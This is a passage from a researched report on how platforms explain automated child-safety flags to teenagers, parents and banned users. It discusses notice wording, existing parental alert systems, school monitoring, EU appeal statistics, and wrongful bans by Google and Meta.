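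Many also worried about mistakes. One 14-year-old described friends who say "I want to kill myself" after a hard test, and another said it would be embarrassing if someone acted on a post that wasn't serious. They disagreed about who should receive an alert, and alerts to schools raised the strongest privacy concerns. A notice should therefore tell the teenager who else has seen or will see the message.

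A distress notice should leave out the score and anything that sounds like a diagnosis, and it probably shouldn't quote a series of old messages. *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025) found that adolescents worried more about the feeling of intrusion than about misuse of their data. The platform still has to say that software detected the message, but it can put the details behind a link.

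Most of the notice should be about help. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), experts generally preferred offering hotlines and other resources over alerting parents, except in a crisis such as explicit suicidal thoughts. One suggested offering a direct chat with a human professional. Hopelab, which works on young people's mental health, recommends immediately referring users to services available in their area and connecting them directly with a licensed counsellor.

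Some evidence suggests teenagers would use links to support services. *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (2026) asked 224 adolescents, with an average age of 16.8, to try prototypes that recommended such services. With both a conversational chatbot and a simple menu, 63% were willing to click on the links, so a platform may not need a chatbot for this. Those who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to click, although this doesn't prove that trust was the cause. People trying a prototype may also behave differently from people in distress.

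The teenager's message "I just wanna die" scored 0.38 (an invented figure) and went to a moderator. The notice to the teenager might read: "An automated check flagged your message in case you're having a hard time. You can talk to someone now, or ignore this if you were joking. A trained reviewer may read your message. We haven't contacted your parents." The platform would have to change either of the last two sentences if it stopped being true.

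### What children of different ages understand

A child who can read numbers can still misunderstand them. In *How should risk be communicated to children* (2009), Ulph, Townsend and Glazebrook showed 106 children aged 7 to 11 pictures of three cups, each with a probability written or drawn underneath, and asked them to choose the cup most likely to hide a ball. The children had three attempts per format and averaged 2.70 correct answers with pie charts, 2.37 with percentages and 1.92 with phrases such as "1 in 10". When each cup used a different format, the average fell to 1.29. Words such as "rarely" worked about as well as pie charts, but nearly half of the children asked to have that format explained.

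The task only required children to find the largest of three probabilities. A child who can do that may still not know what a single score of 73% means for one conversation. Words for probability can also be unclear. Ulph and colleagues cite a study in which people aged 10 to 15 varied widely in the percentages they attached to such words, and had most trouble telling "possibly" from "probably". If a platform uses those two words for different levels of risk, teenagers may miss the difference.

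A bare percentage also doesn't show whom it refers to. For this reason, *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" in medical advice for adults. A platform that must give a number could write "In 7 out of 10 chats like this one, our reviewers found a real problem", if it has checked that this is true. The children's trouble with "1 in 10" and "1 in 100" is a reason to keep the second number the same throughout. A pie chart could show the same proportion to younger children.

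Children's ideas about AI also change with age. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, used coloured-grid puzzles to find out how 106 American schoolchildren, aged about 8 to 14, thought AI reasons. Younger children often believed that AI is intelligent by nature. This idea had disappeared by grade 7, at about age 12, when most children thought AI finds patterns in data. An eight-year-old who reads that "the AI found a problem" may therefore assume that the AI is right, while a 13-year-old is more likely to understand that "the system looks for patterns and sometimes makes mistakes".

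In an earlier design session with eight children, some expected AI to struggle with humour and other non-literal language. The sentence "our system sometimes mistakes jokes for threats" fits that expectation, so it is promising for a notice. Neither part of the research involved moderation, so a team would still need to test the wording.

The age bands and short explanations in Britain's children's code are useful for deciding what form a notice should take, but following the code does not show that a 13-year-old has understood a particular warning. A team can check by asking several teenagers to say in their own words what the warning means and what they would do next.

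### One grooming warning in three versions

Suppose an account that appears to belong to an adult contacted a 14-year-old five days ago and has now asked for secrecy. The invented additive model described earlier gave such a conversation a score of 0.73. The platform could warn the teenager in any of these ways:

- **Score only:** "Grooming risk: 73%."
- **Highlighted pattern:** The screen highlights "don't tell your mum we talk" and labels it "request for secrecy".
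- **Plain reason with a next step:** "This person seems to be an adult and has asked you to keep your chats secret. People who groom teenagers often do this. We could be wrong, and you're not in trouble. You can stop replying, block or report them, or talk to a trained adult now."

The score-only warning is the weakest. It offers no action, which is also the main fault of the general warning that teenagers ranked last. Teenagers can't tell from it what the 73% refers to, and the figure isn't a true probability unless the platform has calibrated the score on live data. A teenager who has come to like the other person could easily decide that their conversation belongs to the remaining 27%. The warning's one advantage is that an offender learns almost nothing from it.

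The highlighted warning gives the teenager something to check, and 17 of the 21 teenagers wanted an explanation. Labelled highlights also saved time for the Snapchat moderators in Calabrese and colleagues' study, but they already knew the rules. A teenager may not know why a request for secrecy matters and could think of an innocent reason for it, such as a surprise party. The highlight also leaves out the age gap, which added more to the invented score than the request did.

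The plain reason with a next step has the best support. It gives the explanation and the action that most of the teenagers asked for, and it requires no understanding of probability. But it is longer, and one 15-year-old in the study by Obajemu and colleagues called the existing warning boring and didn't want to read it. In the same study, 20 of the 21 wanted stronger visual emphasis. The platform could put the opening sentence in bold and turn the actions into buttons.

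This version deliberately omits a ready-made reply to the other person. Obajemu and colleagues included automatic replies among their suggested actions, and some teenagers ranked that design last because continuing the conversation could make things worse. Zhang and colleagues asked 51 parents and 23 teenagers for safe replies to ten simulated grooming messages. They suggested setting boundaries, refusing directly, showing awareness of the risk and avoiding the subject, but nobody tested these replies on a real groomer. Blocking may not be enough either if the other person already has intimate pictures, so the warning also offers contact with a trained adult.

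Nobody has tested these three wordings against one another, and the wording teenagers prefer in an interview may not protect them. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) notes that researchers have designed many interventions but seldom evaluated them realistically. It describes sessions in which 14 teenagers redesigned the characters and risky situations for a simulated social network. *Co-Designing and Evaluating Adolescent Online Safety Nudges with Teens*, a dissertation, then evaluated warnings in such a simulation, parts of which researchers secretly operated. Teenagers found the warnings most useful in high-risk situations, such as exposure to explicit content. A team could show each of the three grooming warnings to a different group in a similar simulation and record who keeps replying, who blocks the account and who asks for help.

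### Whether reasons alarm, shame or teach avoidance

A teenager who learns that a friend may be a groomer could be frightened, perhaps for no reason. A warning that plainly describes what the person did and admits that the system could be wrong should cause less alarm than one that uses the word "predator". Warning rarely also helps, because seven of the teenagers whom Obajemu and colleagues interviewed expected people to stop noticing repeated warnings. A platform that warns about every rude message may therefore weaken its warning about a groomer. Never warning would avoid alarming anyone, but a teenager who is being groomed would have to recognise it alone.

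Shame is a serious objection because it can stop people from asking for help. Two education administrators told Ma and colleagues that teenagers might feel embarrassed to use a safety dashboard or fear the stigma. Ma and colleagues suggest showing anonymous totals, such as the number of peers who flagged similar scams that week, so that nobody feels singled out. This could work for scams, but a count of distressed classmates might make self-harm seem normal or start people guessing who they are. A private notice that doesn't blame the teenager avoids both problems.

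Some teenagers will also learn to avoid detection. An industry professional told Ma and colleagues that someone could use generative AI to tone down messages before the dashboard analysed them. Another adult described a 14-year-old stepdaughter who tries to get around every safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Want to keep teens safe online* cites a European study in which teenagers under surveillance were more secretive and less likely to ask for help. However, parents may also watch secretive children more closely.

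These examples suggest that teenagers avoid detection mainly because they dislike being watched or fear what will happen next. Hiding the reasons for a flag would not change either feeling. None of the teenagers in the Milwaukee interviews said they would stop posting if apps sent alerts about self-harm, but a few thought others might. *Automated Monitoring of Suicidal Adolescents’ Digital Media Use* also found that several adolescents thought monitoring could protect them from harm. The software it proposes would ask permission first and send alerts to the adolescent's own clinician.

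How much it helps someone evade the classifier to know why a message was flagged depends on the harm. A groomer may ask a child for a screenshot of the warning, but will learn little from reading that requests for secrecy are suspicious, since safety lessons already teach this. A bully gains more from an exact list of banned words. With self-harm, a teenager may learn to hide real distress, and the best protection is probably to respond to a flag first with an offer of help.

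## What a parent can be told

If a platform alerts a parent about the message "I just wanna die", the parent will want to know what the teenager wrote, to whom and why. To answer fully, the platform would have to show the parent private messages, perhaps including a friend's replies. Each extra detail may make the alert easier to act on, but it also reduces the teenager's privacy. The platform doesn't face this conflict when it explains the flag to the teenager, who already knows what the messages say.

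Parents need to know how serious the danger seems, how sure the platform is and what they should do that evening. They have little use for word weights or a raw score.

### Decisions behind an alert

The platform first has to decide which flags concern a parent. A suicide plan usually does, because a parent can lock away medicines and stay with the child. So does an adult's request to meet a child in secret. A possible insult in a group chat usually doesn't.

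The platform then has to decide how confident it must be before alerting a parent. With the invented figures used earlier, the threshold was 50%, but it should also depend on what the alert contains. If sending the whole conversation made a mistaken alert three times as harmful, the threshold would rise to 75%. A platform can therefore justify a brief alert at a lower confidence than a detailed one.

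The table shows how the content could vary for the same message.

| Content | What the parent reads | What the teenager loses |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Possible self-harm" | Control over who knows about a possible health problem |
| Category and severity | "Possible self-harm, no plan mentioned" | A little more, because this describes what the messages said |
| Excerpt | "I just wanna die" | The exact words, without the lost game that may explain them |
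| Full conversation | The message, the lost game and the friend's replies | Privacy for everything in the chat, including what the friend wrote |

The excerpt may be the most misleading of these because it looks like proof but leaves out the context that might show the teenager was joking. A reviewer could instead give the parent that context in one sentence, such as "The message came just after a lost game", without quoting anyone.

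The platform also has to decide whether to tell the teenager first. A teenager who hears about the alert in advance can raise the subject themselves, explain a joke or warn the platform that a parent is dangerous. But waiting for a reply could be fatal if the teenager has described a plan for that night. In a grooming case, a teenager who trusts the other person might pass the warning on, giving that person time to delete evidence.

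### Alerts already in use

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains the alerts that a parent can receive after linking their account to a teenager's. Meta has two kinds of alerts for parents, one for searches on Instagram (*New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*, 2026) and one for conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). Apple's Communication Safety feature checks images for nudity on the child's own device. Bark, a monitoring app, scans the messages and accounts that a parent connects to it.

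| System | Trigger | Human review | What the parent sees | What the child sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or a ban over violence | Yes, though the process for bans may differ | Type of concern, any ban and sources of help, but no chat | An invitation to link accounts, which the teenager must accept |
| Instagram search | A few searches for suicide or self-harm terms in a short time | None described | That the teenager repeatedly tried such searches, with expert advice | Helplines instead of results, and a notice when the feature starts |
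| Meta AI | A chat suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm | Yes, for every flagged chat | That the chat suggested a risk, with expert advice | Helplines and encouragement to talk to a trusted adult |
| Apple | A nude image that the child receives or is about to send | None | No alert | A blurred image, a warning and ways to get help |
| Bark | Signs of bullying, self-harm, sexual content and other risks | Mostly automated | An excerpt and advice | Usually no notice of the individual alert |

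None of these companies gives parents an error rate. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it may sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and argues that this is better than staying silent. Meta makes a similar admission about both of its alerts.

Human review will not remove all the false alarms. Meta instructs its reviewers to alert the parent whenever a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and "I just wanna die" is ambiguous unless the surrounding messages make the intent clear. OpenAI's 2025 announcement set a higher threshold, "signs of acute distress". A parent could therefore receive an alert from Meta AI about a conversation that OpenAI's reviewers would not have reported, and could not learn from either company's alert which standard it had used.

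Instagram's search alert is the easiest to explain because its trigger is a count. When a parent reads that their teenager repeatedly searched for terms connected with suicide, that is the actual reason for the alert, not an interpretation of a model's output. The alert doesn't show why the teenager searched, and they might have been worried about a friend or writing an essay. Meta also doesn't disclose the exact number of searches that triggers an alert or the period over which it counts them.

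Both companies have expanded their alerts this year. In July OpenAI began to notify parents when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence, according to Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). In August it added disordered eating to the topics that trigger alerts, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Instagram's search alerts have been available worldwide since August, and in late October Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) described alerts across Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI. Meta AI's alerts started in four English-speaking countries, and Meta promised to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026.

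Meta also shows parents which topics their teenager has asked its chatbot about in the past seven days, whether or not there is any sign of danger. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a screen that divides these topics into categories such as fitness and mental health. Parents see the topic even if the chatbot refused to answer. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* says they don't see the messages. If a teenager asks whether they might be depressed, "mental health" could still appear on a parent's screen even though no classifier had flagged them as at risk. Because the list isn't a warning, it avoids false alarms about danger, but it reveals something about every conversation.

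Apple's original plan, announced in August 2021, would have alerted parents if a child of 12 or under viewed or sent a nude image after being warned that the parent would find out. Critics objected that this could expose gay and transgender children to hostile parents, and Apple launched the feature that December without the alerts. Because the analysis happens on the device, Apple doesn't learn about the image either. The child is warned privately, but no adult steps in if the child ignores the warning.

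### Whether the alerts arrive

The most detailed test of ChatGPT's alerts is in *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the American charity Common Sense Media. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts for imaginary teenagers in crisis and linked each one to a parent. No parent received an alert, even though the conversations lasted between five minutes and an hour and explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

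Two accounts that the institute had used for weeks did produce alerts. On the first account, 990 prompts sent before OpenAI launched its teenage version in August led to two alerts, which arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. On the second account, 450 prompts sent after the launch led to two alerts, both within an hour. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of those 450 prompts called for crisis resources.

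Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that last result and noted that OpenAI disputed the findings. All 251 prompts came from one account, so two alerts is not as poor a result as it would be if each prompt needed its own. A parent needs to hear once or twice that a child may be suicidal, and 251 messages would be useless. The stronger criticism is that neither alert was followed by another as the conversations about suicide and eating disorders continued.

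The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is. The new accounts are reasonable evidence for this, but they were also free, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid. OpenAI also told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, but the institute doesn't say how many of each. Repeating the test with accounts linked for a day, half of them with weeks of ordinary homework questions, would show much more clearly whether history matters.

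Parents who receive no alert should not assume that their child is safe. OpenAI warns on its help page that the alerts may miss concerns and can take a few hours to become active after linking. The institute reports that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of risk on a child's account. Conversations about physical harm produced the most alerts. Those about pornography and health produced some, and those about fraud, hate speech, malware and invasions of privacy produced none. OpenAI has never promised to tell parents about fraud, so the missing alerts are not necessarily classifier errors. The alerts about pornography are harder to explain because OpenAI's current help page doesn't list sexual content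 as a trigger. The company may have changed its policy since the test, or its list may be incomplete, in which case neither parents nor teenagers would know everything the system reports.

### A design that asks for the child's consent

Charalambous, Papagiannis and colleagues (2020), in *A Privacy-Preserving Architecture for the Protection of Adolescents in Online Social Networks*, propose letting families settle these questions in advance. A small device connected to the home router runs the classifiers, so the child's messages can stay in the house. It checks activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for bullying, grooming, distress and other risks. The parent chooses one of three levels of visibility, which takes effect only if the child approves it.

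1. At the lowest level, the parent learns only the kind of risk: "John might be a victim of cyberbullying."
2. The middle level can add the other person's name, along with some of the child's activity, such as disturbing videos they have watched.
3. The highest level also has a link to the suspicious parts of the chat, which the parent can open only after an incident.

The settings expire every six months, so the family has to discuss them again as the child grows. The child receives warnings directly, can see what the parent can see, and can report a wrong flag.

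This is more open with the child than any of the commercial systems, but the child's consent may not be entirely free. The default is the highest level of visibility, and a 12-year-old whose parent wants that level may find it hard to refuse. The child can also change what the parent sees. This protects a teenager from an intrusive parent, but a groomer could persuade a child to reduce the visibility. Delaying any reduction by a few days and notifying both parent and child might help with some of these problems.

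The technology is more dated than the idea, because the device works by decrypting browser traffic, while teenagers mostly use apps on phones, often away from home. A platform could offer the same three levels in its own settings without decrypting anything.

### How parents and teenagers see the same conversation

Parents and teenagers may disagree about whether there is anything to report. Zhang and colleagues, who tested both groups' responses to simulated grooming messages, cite earlier research in which teenagers saw unplanned chats with new people as friendly and parents saw them as a threat. An alert saying "Your child is talking to a stranger" would alarm many parents about something their child considers normal. An alert saying "An adult has asked your child to keep their chats secret" would describe behaviour that both can recognise as a warning sign.

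The participants also wrote replies they thought would put a teenager at greater risk. These included accepting an advance, encouraging the other person to go further, revealing loneliness and dismissing concerns about safety. Real grooming conversations may contain replies like these, and a parent who reads them in an excerpt could easily blame the child. If a platform has to quote a grooming conversation, it should quote the adult's requests and leave out the child's answers.

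The study can't show how often a particular parent and child would disagree. The researchers recruited the 51 parents and 23 teenagers from different households to avoid embarrassment or arguments at home. They asked the parents to answer as if they were their own children.

Most of the teenagers in the Milwaukee interviews described earlier favoured alerts, though they disagreed about who should receive them.

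### When a school receives the alert

Many American schools use software such as Gaggle, GoGuardian or Securly to search what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Alerts go to school staff, who decide whether to involve parents or the police. Pupils have usually not meaningfully agreed to this, because they need the account to do their homework.

The best public count of false alarms comes from Lawrence, Kansas. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms about homework. If the officials judged correctly, Gaggle's precision, the share of flagged incidents that were real issues, was a little over a third. These errors remained even though Gaggle's staff review what its software finds before alerting a school.

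In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her about looking Mexican made an offensive joke in a school chat about killing Mexicans. The software flagged it, and the police arrested her before the morning was over. According to the Associated Press, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. The chief executive of Gaggle, which makes the software, said the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment. The message did contain a threat, and highlighting the word "kill" would have accurately explained why the software flagged it, but the adults also needed the surrounding conversation and time to read it.

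Alerts have also led to help. In December 2024 the *New York Times* described a 16-year-old in Neosho, Missouri, who used a school laptop one night to tell a friend that she planned to overdose. The alert reached a school counsellor, who contacted the police. By the time an officer woke her mother, the girl had taken about 15 pills, and they rushed her to hospital. Her mother had not known that the school was monitoring what she typed.

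Such cases show that monitoring can save a life but not how often it does. The Associated Press found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years. Some of those pupils may have been in immediate danger and others may have gone through a frightening experience they didn't need, but the total doesn't show how many of each there were. School staff told researchers at RAND, an American research institute, that the software had identified pupils nobody knew were at risk. But RAND's 2023 report found very little research on whether the software is accurate or prevents suicide.

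Schools also have to store what they collect. In March 2025 the *Seattle Times* and the Associated Press reported that the school district in Vancouver, Washington, had accidentally given their journalists almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents in response to a records request. The documents included writing about depression and suicide. An alert that contained only a category would not reveal what the pupil wrote if it were released by mistake.

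### How much to disclose

The best argument for fuller disclosure is that a parent can't act on a category alone. "Possible self-harm" could refer to a song lyric or to a plan for that night, which call for very different responses. The two alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute received after the launch didn't even show when the conversation had taken place. A parent may also recognise a child's sense of humour better than any reviewer, so more detail could help them correct the classifier's mistake.

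Companies that sell monitoring software argue strongly that parents should be able to read their children's chats. BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls* criticizes the controls for not letting parents read a linked teenager's transcripts. BrightCanary has a commercial reason to say so, but many parents of younger children would agree.

However, a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may stop writing where anyone can help. On ChatGPT, either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, which ends the alerts. The parent finds out about the unlinking, but a teenager could also open another account. A system that feels like surveillance may therefore lose some teenagers, including some of those most at risk. This prediction is plausible and fits the European study of secretive teenagers mentioned earlier, but nobody has published an experiment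 comparing how many teenagers leave under different levels of disclosure to parents.

The most serious objection to alerting parents is that some children are in danger at home, because a more accurate classifier would not remove that danger. One of the institute's imaginary teenagers, Amara, was a suicidal 14-year-old with a dead mother and an abusive father. The tester playing her wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute treats the lack of an alert as a failure in her case, as in the others. She needed help, but an alert to her father might have made things worse. In a 2022 survey by CDT, 29% of LGBTQ+ pupils said school monitoring had outed them or someone they knew.

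A reviewer who reads that a parent is abusive should be able to send the case to a crisis service or child protection staff instead of alerting the parent. Teenagers could also name a trusted adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. OpenAI already lets adults choose one person for it to contact if they seem to be at risk of suicide. A teenager can link only to a parent or guardian, and only one at a time.

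The evidence supports giving parents a short summary rather than a category alone or an excerpt, although no study has compared the three with real parents. Without quoting the teenager, a few sentences can tell a parent most of what they need in order to act: when the message was sent, whether it mentioned a plan, whether a person has reviewed it and how often such alerts are wrong. A trained reviewer should write or check the summary, because a language model could invent a detail that sends a family to hospital.

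Grooming justifies telling the parent more. The parent needs the other person's account name to block and report them, and an adult who asks a child for sexual pictures has a weak claim to keeping that request private. The case for telling the parent more is also stronger when the child is younger, because the parent is then more likely to be the right person to deal with the problem.

### A sample alert

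Suppose the teenager, here called Sam, has written about self-harm before, and a reviewer can't decide whether "I just wanna die" was a joke. The message scored 0.82, and the platform has confirmed that about 8 in 10 reviewed cases with similar scores involved real distress. The parent might read:

> On Tuesday at about 9 pm, Sam sent a message that may be about self-harm. Our software flagged it and a trained reviewer has read it, but we can't be sure what Sam meant. About 2 in 10 alerts like this are false alarms. The message didn't mention a plan, but that doesn't rule one out. Please talk to Sam today. Ask how things are going and whether they have thought about hurting themselves, and listen before you decide what to do. If you think Sam is in danger now, call the emergency services and stay with Sam. We've told Sam we are contacting you. We haven't shared Sam's messages.

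The parent's lock screen should show only that there is an important message about Sam's account, so that a brother or sister can't read the rest. Instagram's alerts work similarly, and tapping one opens a full screen with the explanation. Below the text, the platform could add a helpline for the parent and a button to report a mistaken alert. Those reports would help the platform check the figure of 2 in 10, although parents can be wrong too, since a teenager who was serious may tell them it was a joke.

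## Telling users why they were restricted and hearing appeals

A parent who receives a mistaken alert can report the error and carry on, but a user whose account was closed over suspected child abuse has to persuade the platform to reverse its decision, often without access to the photos and messages that might help. Telling users why they were restricted can help correct mistakes, because they may have information that was unavailable to the classifier and the reviewer, such as who took a photograph and why.

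To contest the decision, the user needs:

1. The item that led to it, or a description if the platform can't lawfully show it. Otherwise someone with 20,000 photos has to guess.
2. The exact rule. "Child safety" could mean sharing a nude picture or sending messages to a child.
3. Whether software or a person decided. If a reviewer has already confirmed the flag, the appeal has to supply something the reviewer didn't have.
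4. The kind of evidence that would change the outcome, such as a doctor's letter or proof that someone hacked the account.
5. A person with the authority to reverse the decision.

The statement of reasons required by EU law should identify the restricted item, the rule applied and any use of automation. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, calls it the most developed example of such a record. But the law doesn't require a platform to describe what evidence would lead it to reverse a decision. It does require qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and it bars platforms from leaving those decisions entirely to software. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended in June that companies let users explain their appeals in writing and prioritize human review in borderline cases.

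### What users receive

Platforms must send copies of their statements of reasons to a public EU database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports.

Platforms' reports and statements often disagree about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as non-automated, although it made them almost instantly. TikTok marked 91% as fully automated. Users therefore can't rely on this part of the statement to find out whether a person looked at their case.

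The grounds are often vague too. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate from *Automated Transparency* (2024) that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms, not on a law. Relying on the terms isn't necessarily bad for users, because a ban for breaking them doesn't formally accuse anyone of a crime. But many statements give little more detail. Ranucci and colleagues review earlier research in which nearly half of the platforms studied provided no meaningful information beyond a compulsory category.

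One of the 17 categories is "protection of minors", which includes age restrictions. The catch-all category for other violations of a platform's terms also includes age restrictions, along with nudity and adult sexual material. A platform that removes a picture because its owner is too young could therefore accurately file the removal under either category. The number of entries under "protection of minors" doesn't show how many people were accused of abusing children, and some such accusations may be filed under other categories.

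Ranucci and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to match 447 policy documents to the categories. The model chose the catch-all for 21% of its assignments, often alongside a more specific category. But in a test sample, a human annotator agreed with only about 30% of the specific categories the model assigned. The overlap in the official list is therefore stronger evidence than the model's assignments.

A vague database entry also doesn't prove that the user received a vague notice. The database excludes the moderated content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database also omits the options for redress, which matter only to the person concerned.

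The best-known evidence for giving users reasons is now mainly of historical interest. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteers run most forums. They used regression models to compare users' behaviour after removals with and without explanations. Users who received explanations were less likely to have a later post removed, and explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots.

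The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so forums that explain removals may differ in other ways, such as having more patient moderators. The result is also about users learning to follow a forum's rules, and a wrongly accused user has no rule to learn. If moderators removed a harmless post and its author then avoided the subject, that would count as a success in the study. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) is a later study of bystanders rather than the users whose posts were removed, so it is not a replication. It found that people in two Reddit forums who saw explanations given to others went on to post more than similar users who hadn't.

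### How often appeals succeed

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of 165 million appeals. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from the platforms' own reports that they did so in 39% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46% for TikTok, 12% for Snapchat and 10% for YouTube.

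These figures are not error rates, because most people never appeal. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, equal to less than 3% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative in the same period. TikTok's reported precision of 97.6% implies that a similar share of flags, 2.4%, were wrong. The comparison is rough, since some complaints concern other kinds of decisions.

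Appeals against child-safety decisions succeed much less often. The European Commission's 2025 report on the temporary scanning law gives figures for messaging services in the EU.

| Company | Year | Appeals | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3% |
| Google | 2024 | 216 | 19 | 9% |
| Meta | 2023 | About 254,500 | About 11,600 | 5% |
| Meta | 2024 | About 76,900 | About 1,800 | 2% |
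| Yubo | 2023 | 1,159 | About 50 | 4% |
| Yubo | 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Reversal rates may be low because decisions about abuse material are more accurate, since many come from hash matching. Real offenders also have little to lose by appealing, which could lower the rates further. But low rates could equally mean that reviewers are reluctant to restore anyone accused of child abuse, or that innocent users don't know what to rebut. Yubo's appeals fell by 97% in a year while its cases fell by 42%, and the report doesn't explain why.

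EU users can also take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in late 2025 went against the platforms. Many of these bodies' rulings result from missing evidence, so this figure doesn't prove that platforms are usually wrong. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that one body, Appeals Centre Europe, could not review the content in over 7,000 of its decisions. In the 3,000 cases where it could, it sided with the user 59% of the time. At another body, User Rights, 66% of decisions in cases that called for the restricted content rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

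Winning doesn't guarantee a result either. Users who complained to User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. Some of the article's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in stronger enforcement, but these figures also show the limits of its influence.

### Google and a father's medical photographs

In February 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem, and a nurse then asked the parents to send photos for a doctor to review. His phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him to NCMEC, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), which calls him Mark. A human moderator would presumably have confirmed the flag before Google took these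 steps.

Google's notice mentioned "harmful content" that might be illegal and linked to a list of possible reasons, including child sexual abuse. Mark guessed what had happened and explained the infection in his appeal. Google rejected it a few days later without giving a reason. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred, but they couldn't reach him at first because he had lost the email address and phone number that Google provided. Google rejected a second appeal that included the police report.

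Google gave its reasons only when the newspaper asked. The reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos and had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like an innocent family moment. If Google had told him this at the start, he could have sent the doctor's diagnosis and explained who was in the video.

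The classifier had recognised an explicit picture of a child. The error lay in the missing context and in an appeal where Mark's evidence had no visible effect. A heat map or other explanation of the model would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed what the classifier had recognised. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that police cleared both Mark and a Houston father in a similar case, but neither man recovered his account.

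*Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) describes the case of a mother in Colorado, for whom identifying the item would have made more difference. She needed weeks to discover that her nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. Google restored her account after four months, when the New York Times raised the case, but didn't tell her. Google later changed its process and promised to give suspended users more information about the reason, as Douek and Stamos noted at the time.

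### Meta's bans and automated appeals

In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, often over accusations of child sexual exploitation. CTV News reported that more than 500 people had contacted the BBC, although not all of them faced that accusation and nobody has checked every complaint.

*Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules*, a BBC story reposted by Muffett (2025), describes the case of David, from Aberdeen. Meta told him that he had broken its standards on "child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity", a group of rules that covers everything from a nude picture to the abuse of a child. He appealed the same day, and Meta then permanently disabled his account.

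Human review did not always correct these mistakes. Slashdot quotes a BBC report that a human moderator upheld one user's ban in June 2025. Instagram restored his account with an apology in late July, then banned him again within hours of the BBC asking Meta about the case. Meta has not explained what caused such errors. A faithful explanation of the classifier might have helped Meta's engineers find a feature that the wrongly flagged posts shared, but the users mainly needed to know which post was at issue.

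In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would take over more of this work. People would still handle high-risk decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts, according to Particle News. Meta said its early tests had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation with over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July a Meta spokesman was giving broader but more modest figures, saying the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations.

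A 13% reduction means 87 mistakes for every 100 that staff would have made, but Meta didn't give the total number of mistakes or a separate figure for child safety. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that a Meta executive estimated in early 2025 that 10% to 20% of the company's removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

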